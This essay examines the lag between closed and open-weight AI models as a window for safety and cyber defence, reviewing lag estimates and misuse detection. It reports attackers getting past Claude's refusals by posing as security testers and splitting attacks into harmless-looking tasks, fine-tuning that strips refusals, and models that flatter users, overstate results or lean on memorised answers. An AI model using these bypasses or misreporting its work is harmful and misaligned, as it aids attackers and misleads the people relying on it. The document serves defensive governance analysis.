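# The open-weight lag as a time window for safety and governance

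## The lag and the argument built on it

The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed AI model and the release of an open-weight model with similar capabilities. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their most capable models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Some months later, another developer, in 2026 usually a Chinese one, publishes a model of roughly the same ability that anyone can download. A good deal of AI safety and governance planning relies on this delay. While only the closed model exists, its developer can monitor how people use it and cut off those who misuse it. Everyone else has time to prepare for the open-weight model, whose use nobody can monitor or cut off.

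### Open and closed weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers its developer adjusts during training. A large language model has billions of them. They determine what the model does, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most releases leave out the training data and the training process, so "open-weight" is more accurate. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service the developer controls.

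Keeping the weights private lets a developer do several things that it can't do otherwise:

- It can monitor use, look for patterns of abuse, and run filters that block harmful questions and answers.
- It can check who its customers are and ban those who break the rules.
- It can repair safeguards. When someone finds a trick that gets past a refusal, one fix on the developer's servers covers every user.
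- It can withdraw the model.

Developers do withdraw models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses this episode as its example of what a closed developer can undo. Governments can also force a withdrawal. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* mentions a US Commerce Department order that made Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline.

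These controls sometimes fail. According to R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking*, Cloudflare's security chief found that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, refused to write an attack on live infrastructure but complied after an unrelated change to its environment. Closed weights therefore don't guarantee good behaviour, but they do let the developer try again after a failure.

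### Why nobody can take an open release back

A developer can't take back open weights after releasing them. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million monthly downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face. If a similar fault turned up in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't change the copies already on other people's machines, so the fix would only help users who chose to install it. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one.

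Safeguards on open-weight models don't hold up well either. Filters are separate programs from the model, so a person who runs it privately can leave them out. Refusals are trained into the weights, but fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) removes them. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that were fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards, and said that current protective techniques withstand a couple of hundred steps of such training at best.

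Developers therefore have to take every precaution before release. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more testing, in which it fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available, and released it. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note that hundreds of versions without guardrails followed. They also complain that the decision rested on OpenAI's judgment alone, with no outside standard to check it against.

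The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, observes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open weights benefit users, who can keep their data private and build on a model that no provider can change or discontinue. But a model that anyone can download may still be hard to run. Commey (2026) makes this point in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, citing the recommendation by the Chinese developer Moonshot to use at least 64 AI accelerator chips for its Kimi K3 model. A criminal with a laptop therefore gains little from Kimi K3 on the day of its release, while a well-funded group gains a lot.

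### The lag and the window

Evaluators measure the lag by giving open and closed models the same tasks. The lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open model that matches its score.

The length of the lag depends on the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched a four-month-old closed model on short hacking exercises but only a model nearly seven months old on long simulated attacks. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that the security company Semgrep saw GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's coding agent at detecting one common class of software flaw. But Semgrep's co-founder said that no open model came close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks. An open model can therefore match the frontier at finding flaws and still be far behind at exploiting them, which is the ability that worries defenders more.

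The window is the part of the lag that defenders can use. It opens once they know about a capability and can respond to it, which may be well after the closed model's release, for example if the developer's testing misses a dangerous ability. It closes when an equivalent open model appears, or earlier for an attacker who steals the closed model's weights, buys access to it through an intermediary, or trains a model on its outputs (distillation).

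People who talk about "the window" sometimes mean different periods. Lee Klarich, the technology chief of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gave organisations three to five months before AI-driven exploits become "the new norm". Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months. Both could happen without anyone publishing model weights.

Commey's paper has a formula for whether a window does any good. A developer gives selected defenders a model first, and the public gets it τ years later. Defenders finish deploying protection at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at an average rate of λ per year, and both times are random, independent and exponentially distributed. The chance that protection arrives before both the substitute and the public release is

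μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The formula also applies when somebody else's open model ends the delay. In Commey's baseline, defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers about a year (λ = 0.95). The defenders' chance of success is then 42% with a three-month delay, 60% with six months and 70% with twelve. Commey also tries slow defenders, who need two years on average, against attackers who need three months. These defenders have an 11% chance with a year's delay, and still 11% if the public release never comes. The inputs are assumptions, as Commey says, and the real rates are unmeasured. But the second case shows that a long lag can give defenders almost no window.

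### The premises

The argument that the delay is valuable for safety goes like this:

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in closed models.
2. While the weights stay closed, the developer's controls limit misuse of those capabilities.
3. Open-weight models with similar capabilities follow after a delay.
4. Defenders can build useful protection during that delay.
5. Therefore the length of the delay matters for safety.

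*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) supplied much of the reasoning for the claim that dangers appear at the frontier and then spread. The paper treats a model's performance as a function of how much its developer spends on training compute. Hardware price performance determines how many computing operations that money buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations produce. As both improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. A given budget also buys more performance, which keeps the biggest spenders ahead.

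Pilz and colleagues concluded that the success of society's defences depends on a "critical period" between when the biggest spenders discover a harmful capability and when it reaches malicious or careless people. An open release can shorten that period, because once one developer has trained a model and published its weights, others can use it without paying to train their own.

In their model, the richest developers reach a given capability first, but whether they keep their weights closed is a separate, commercial choice. Meta is rich and released the weights of its Llama models. AISI has found the most capable models to be closed in all its cyber testing since 2023, so the premise that the leading models are closed has held so far, but a single open release by a leading developer could make it false. Pilz and colleagues also note that some dangers may come from small specialised models.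 AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3, a language model of the same year. If a dangerous tool takes so little computing to train, its first version might well be open, in which case there would be no lag.

The premise that closed access limits misuse holds only if the weights stay private. Meta initially restricted Llama to researchers who applied for it, but the weights were on the open internet a week later, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

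Bernardi and colleagues are more useful on what defenders could do with the time. They separate measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who gets them from measures that reduce the harm once a capability is available. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick staff into giving up passwords. A company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, train people to spot the emails, and limit which files one stolen password can open. These measures don't require control over the model, so they still work after an open release.

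The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with over 100 expert contributors, found little concrete evidence about how well such measures work against AI-enabled harm. Some fields may also favour the attacker whatever the defender does. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very good protein model could easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The premise that defences can be built in time is therefore plausible for ordinary computer security but much more doubtful for biology.

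### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) makes the fullest case for treating the delay as preparation time. Toner, an AI policy researcher, starts from an argument she finds common in AI safety circles: AI will make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or build biological weapons, some people will certainly try, and society isn't ready, so the only remedy is to stop dangerous models from spreading. She accepts all of this except the remedy, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed.

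Her objection depends on the difference between a frontier target and a fixed-capability target. A policy with a frontier target concerns whichever models are the best at the time. For example, a government that wants to know how quickly AI is approaching human-level ability has a frontier target, and it can watch the few developers with enormous computing clusters. A policy with a fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. A terrorist could use any model that reaches that level, even if better models exist.

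The two kinds of target differ because training the very best model gets more expensive every year, while reproducing any particular level of performance quickly gets cheaper. Toner says that a level of performance that once needed a world-class cluster can often be reproduced on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Trying to permanently prevent the spread of a fixed AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective over time.

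Toner disagrees with the many advocates of open models who think the argument can stop there, because the attacks would still be coming. She proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. She wants this preparation to include using frontier models for defence, as well as plenty of work that involves no AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment.

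In Toner's account, the buffer starts once there is a clear forecast that a capability is coming, so it can start before the lag does, when no model has the capability yet. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had already started. The early part of a buffer is good for slow work, like building vaccine factories, but until the new model exists, defenders can't use it to find their own weaknesses.

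She sees two ways to enlarge the buffer. One is to delay wide availability with limited, targeted restrictions. She values the existing practice of keeping frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later, and accepts calling it nonproliferation if others want to use the term. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for instance through uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Better forecasting takes nothing away from users of open models, so it is easier to defend, but it requires governments to spend money on a danger that hasn't arrived.

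Toner acknowledges that this approach might fail. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new misuse threats arrive within a few years, together with economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and the possible loss of control over superintelligent systems. The buffer could fail even against a single threat if critical infrastructure proves very hard to secure, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the second case there would be no buffer, because the dangerous capability would never have been limited to closed models. She claims only that making the most of each buffer is better than trying to lock capabilities away indefinitely, and she limits this claim to misuse, leaving AI takeover aside.

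Critics of the window argument object to different parts of it. Those who expect cheap specialised models or open-weight models at the frontier reject premise 1, that dangers appear first in closed models. Those who stress jailbreaks, theft and the access that attackers already have doubt premise 2, that closed access limits misuse. Arguments over benchmarks and distillation concern the delay in premise 3, and arguments over how fast anyone can patch the systems of a hospital or power grid concern premise 4. Others grant all four premises but deny that a longer delay is worthwhile, because it might leave defenders worse equipped or speed up the race between developers.

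## How long the lag is, and whether it is shrinking

Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about two to eight months. All of them put open-weight models behind closed ones, so premise 3 of the window argument, that open models follow after a delay, seems fairly well supported. But the spread matters for planning, because a few months make a large difference to the defenders' chances in Commey's baseline.

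### General ability

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The lag at release was 95 days for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

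A lag measured on the day an open model is released is a low point, because it then grows until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days at release and had grown to 93 days by 3 December, when there was still no better open model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on the index. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points. The scores behind these estimates are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6, with an uncertainty interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months before Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.5, released three days after it. The intervals for other models are lopsided in the same direction, so much of the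 error is probably shared and the order of the models is more reliable than the intervals suggest, but the one-month change in the lag may still be noise.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the lag with a different method, using data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla's fit gives a lag of 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described Mozilla's report as partly advocacy, but the estimate is similar to Epoch's.

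### Hacking ability

Most estimates of the lag in hacking are somewhat longer. AISI's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months combines the results of two quite different tests.

One of the tests is a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI rates 18 of them as suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty. Its four-month lag is based on this comparison.

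The other test, called The Last Ones, is an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking.

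AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't carry out a long plan. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results don't transfer to a well-guarded company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

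Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to hacking, using 291 tasks and ten security professionals. It found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The figure is based on GLM-5, an open model from February 2026, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*.

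The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, uses a statistical method to combine results from many benchmarks, estimating task difficulty and model ability together. On its scale, 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it 91% of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of about four months, but similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

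Z.ai followed in August 2026 with GLM-5.3. The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that CAISI estimated the model was around four months behind leading American systems. In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) likened its skill at building exploits to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which was also about four months older. But in October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the same model six to seven months behind on a hacking version of Epoch's index.

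### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ even when evaluators test the same open model:

| Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, five fields combined, as reported by The Decoder | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | about 6 months |
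| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, hacking, as reported by The Straits Times | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

The measured lag depends largely on which skill is tested. Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show no lag in detecting software flaws. The model scored 84.5% on a public benchmark, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a benchmark for turning flaws into exploits, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5.

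The lag is even longer for attacks with many dependent stages. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen such attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That would make the lag about eight months, though Irregular did not give this figure.

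A combined index averages over differences between skills, so its estimate of the lag depends on which benchmarks it includes. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro nearly matched the best American models at mathematics but was much further behind at abstract reasoning, software and hacking. Benchmarks that every good model passes hide the lag. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one of CAISI's high-school mathematics tests and Mythos Preview 99.5%, but on a test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

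Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or not, but CAISI keeps that programming test private. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test it built itself. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that people who test open models through outside hosting companies may get a degraded version, which would make the gap look larger. CAISI avoids this by running the downloaded weights on its own servers.

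Irregular found another problem when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source programs. Code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also use remembered code, so it's unclear whether this makes the lag look shorter or longer.

Finally, evaluators don't all compare the same groups of models. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, while CAISI included Mythos Preview, which only selected users had. CAISI's trend lines also compare Chinese models with American ones, rather than open models with closed ones. The two comparisons are mostly the same because the best open models are usually Chinese. But Amazon's Ergo, which lags by 175 days, shows that an American open model can be further behind than a Chinese one.

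### Whether the lag is shrinking

The best evidence that the lag is shrinking comes from AISI's internal tests. Open models from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind closed models, and the two AISI tested in 2026 were four to seven months behind. But two models are a small sample, and the ranges overlap. The closed models that the open models matched also date from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. AISI says it can't predict from its result whether open models will repeat those jumps.

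In Mozilla's fit, the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year. A fitted curve is weak evidence for that forecast, and the other measurements don't show open models catching up nearly that fast.

Epoch's general lag rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. In May CAISI said that DeepSeek V4-Pro was eight months behind and that the gap between Chinese and American models was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda and pointed out that Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly steady gap. Two months later, CAISI's overall figure for GLM-5.2 was six months, so the widening didn't continue. Raschka's lags show no clear trend either: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July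 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

Any trend in the lag is also hard to measure. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues against using one set of benchmarks for models of every period, because old tests are too easy to separate new models and new tests are too hard to separate old ones. This objection may apply to AISI's comparison between years, which relies on a fixed set with only eight expert tasks. The 2026 matches were the same on AISI's full set of 96 tasks, but AISI uses the smaller set for comparisons with earlier models.

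The lag on AISI's hacking tests narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. The evidence does not establish that the lag in general ability has narrowed or widened. In the later hacking results on GLM-5.3, the lag is still between four and seven months, so that range is reasonable for planning, although an attack that only requires finding flaws could arrive sooner.

### How big the gap is

Closed models can improve a little or a great deal in a given number of months, so a lag in months doesn't show how far ahead they are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older. Both scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. In CAISI's exploit-building tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while Mythos Preview, a model two months older, scored 57%.

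Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general measure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how far behind the model was at hacking, though it gives no lag in months. On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, and the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

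The institutes also gave the models 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The best models exploited an average of 20 of them to run code of their choosing, which would let an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 exploited none this way. These tests are preliminary, but this difference is probably more informative for a defender than any estimate of the lag in months.

Epoch's general index has the same feature. Epoch describes the 8-point gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). At that pace, open models would need more than eight months to close a gap that Epoch reports as a four-month lag.

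One way to account for the speed of the frontier is to divide the lag by the time that closed models take to double their time horizon. The midpoints of AISI's ranges are 8 months for 2025 and 5.5 months for 2026. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the frontier doubled every 8 months in 2025 and every 4.7 months in 2026:

- 2025: 8 / 8 = 1.0 doubling
- 2026: 5.5 / 4.7 ≈ 1.2 doublings

In this example, the lag measured in months shrinks by almost a third, but open models fall further behind on task length. At first they can handle tasks half as long as the best closed models can, and later only about 44% as long.

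The result depends heavily on the assumed doubling times. Lyptus Research measured a doubling time for hacking of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. If 5.7 months applied to both years, the gap fell from 1.4 doublings to 1.0, and open models did catch up somewhat. Testing that assumption would require knowing whether the frontier sped up between 2025 and 2026, and by how much.

### Unreleased models and the start of the clock

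All of these lags start when a closed model is released, but developers have their models before then. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch has made a similar point, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means*. If a developer keeps a model private for two months and an open equivalent follows four months after release, the capability has existed for six months before anyone can download it.

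The extra two months lengthen the window if the developer lets defenders use the model during that time, but not if it tells nobody about the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders without releasing it to the public, so they could start looking for flaws at once. A count like Raschka's leaves that time out because it starts with the first closed model that the public can use.

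The window can also close earlier than the measured lag suggests. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack a simulated network. An attacker willing to use Moonshot's service therefore had access to much of what the open weights would offer, up to eleven days sooner.

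### Who can afford to use an open model

An open model's price affects how many people can use it and how often. AISI paired closed models with open ones and compared their costs on short tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

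For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times. Repetition won't help much with a step the model can't do, and DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get far into the network. But for tasks it can do, an attacker can try many more targets for the same money. GLM-5.3 is more expensive and more capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users.

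Low prices may also make up for some of the lag. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million. That is about 1.8 doublings, more than the gap between open and closed models in the calculations above. If open models gain as much from extra tokens, which Lyptus's result doesn't establish, an attacker could make up several months of the lag by spending more on each attempt.

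The low prices are for models run by hosting companies, which could monitor their customers. Attackers who want to avoid monitoring need their own hardware, and Kimi K3's weights alone take up about 1.56 terabytes. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points below. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year or less. The relevant lag for a lone attacker working offline could therefore be several months longer than the usual estimates.

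## Closed deployment as early warning of misuse

An attacker who can't run a large open model on their own hardware has to use someone else's service. If they choose a closed model, its developer may learn how people misuse a capability months before anyone can download an equivalent model, and can warn the likely victims. Defenders who didn't know about the danger can then use those months to prepare.

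### From logs to warnings

Detection usually starts with classifiers, programs that check for harmful content in users' requests and in the model's replies, before or after the replies are sent. Anthropic also uses software that summarises large volumes of conversations to find patterns of misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* notes that other leads come from outside the company. For example, a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account producing pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

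Investigators then work out what the person was doing and, if they can, who the person is. The developer bans the accounts and may pass "indicators" to authorities and other companies. These are traces such as network addresses, domain names and malware, which others can look for in their own systems. Some cases end up in a public threat report. Most of this is impossible when people run the weights themselves:

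| Step | What it reveals | What is lost when users run the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and classifiers | Requests, replies and their timing, including failed attempts | The developer receives nothing, and the user decides whether to keep logs |
| Investigation | How separate requests fit together, the targets, sometimes the person | Investigators have to work from traces on victims' systems |
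| Account bans | Whether the person returns, and how | There is no account to close |
| Sharing of indicators | Traces that other companies can search for, sometimes before an attack succeeds | Victims and security companies can still share traces, but usually after an attack |
| Public reports | Methods that many attackers may soon adopt | Reports can only cover attacks that somebody noticed |

Hosting companies can ban customers too, but a banned customer can take the same open weights to another host.

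Monitoring may also deter attackers. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers held back from using closed models because the logs could later expose their methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 removed that risk because a group can run it privately on eight high-end chips. This is plausible, but Saxe doesn't say how many attackers held back, and plenty evidently didn't.

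### GTG-1002

The best-known case is GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a group it says is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and described it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to the report, the group used Claude Code, a programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

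The operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. In one example Claude worked for one to four hours, finding a weakness, writing an exploit for it and exploring the network behind it. A human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

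Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. At the peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second.

The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the operation. Over the next ten days it traced the operation's extent, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with authorities. It also improved its classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

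The logs also showed where the attackers struggled. Claude often overstated its results, for example by reporting stolen credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything. A victim examining its own network would probably never have learned this.

Outside security researchers doubted the 80 to 90% figure and complained that Anthropic had published no indicators. The second complaint is clearly right, because without network addresses or malware samples, other companies couldn't search their systems for the group or check the attribution to China. The 80 to 90% figure is also less dramatic than it sounds, since humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, and the group relied mostly on existing open-source hacking tools. But defenders needed to know that someone had automated most of an intrusion against real targets,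 even if Claude's share was somewhat lower.

Saxe considers GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, the first open model widely accepted as capable of this kind of long, independent work. If so, Anthropic detected the campaign about nine months before an open model could have run it, and disclosed it publicly about seven months before. An earlier open model may have been good enough with the right software around it, which would have made the warning shorter.

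### The 2026 threat reports

By September 2026, the method had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One French-speaking activist pursued 42 political and media organisations and related targets, and breached at least 14. A criminal affiliated with the ShinyHunters group collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

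Other cases in the report concern security defences. A Chinese-speaking group that included at least two undergraduates used Claude to search network appliances for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild any that was detected until the products no longer recognised it. This is a useful warning for any company that relies on recognising known malware.

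This report is easier to check than the one on GTG-1002 because it includes indicators for several groups, and Microsoft had already described one of the Russian group's methods, which involved hijacking hotel Wi-Fi.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk based on the person's intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the actual or potential harm. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The paper interprets this as a shift by attackers towards more dangerous uses, but acknowledges that better detection may have contributed. The sample also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the change may partly reflect which cases Anthropic understood well.

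Google's reports combine evidence from its Gemini models with evidence from victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on Gemini, the group's own research, and investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response company. The two kinds of evidence arrive at different times, as two cases in Google's September report show. An espionage group linked to China was using Gemini to design an automated hacking framework, and Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets while the group was still trying to build the framework. In the other case, Mandiant investigated an attacker who had taken over an organisation's cloud servers and used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. Mandiant could have investigated that attack whichever model the attacker used, but its investigation came after the credentials had been stolen.

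Google reported seeing no "fully autonomous pipelines" used against real targets by September, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In November Google described a framework called exploit_agent that analyses and exploits flaws with no human involved, and linked it to activity against French websites. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google also found that agents could compare software before and after a security update, work out what the update had fixed, and build an exploit to use against anyone who hadn't installed it. Defenders who read both reports had good reason to shorten their deadlines for installing updates.

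OpenAI's 2026 reports are more about propaganda and fraud. According to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, OpenAI described an Iranian operation in October that used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. In August it banned Russian accounts promoting a fake think tank. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the investigation began with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much larger operation, including a website of copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia.

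### Who is missing from the sample

Careful attackers may avoid monitored services, in which case all this evidence would miss them. Kyle Chan uses the term "safety arbitrage" for malicious groups seeking out the least restrictive systems. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* proposes common American and Chinese safety guidelines to prevent it, but people who run open weights themselves can ignore any guidelines written for services. If Saxe is right that monitoring deters attackers, it also makes the evidence less complete, because the people it deters don't appear in it.

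Because of this bias, the reports can establish that a kind of misuse happens, but they can't show how common it is or that some other kind doesn't happen. Only 54 of the 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' sample used Claude for lateral movement, which means getting from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Attackers may rarely have used AI for this, or they may have used models that Anthropic doesn't see. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which may mean that the safeguards worked or that the company missed something.

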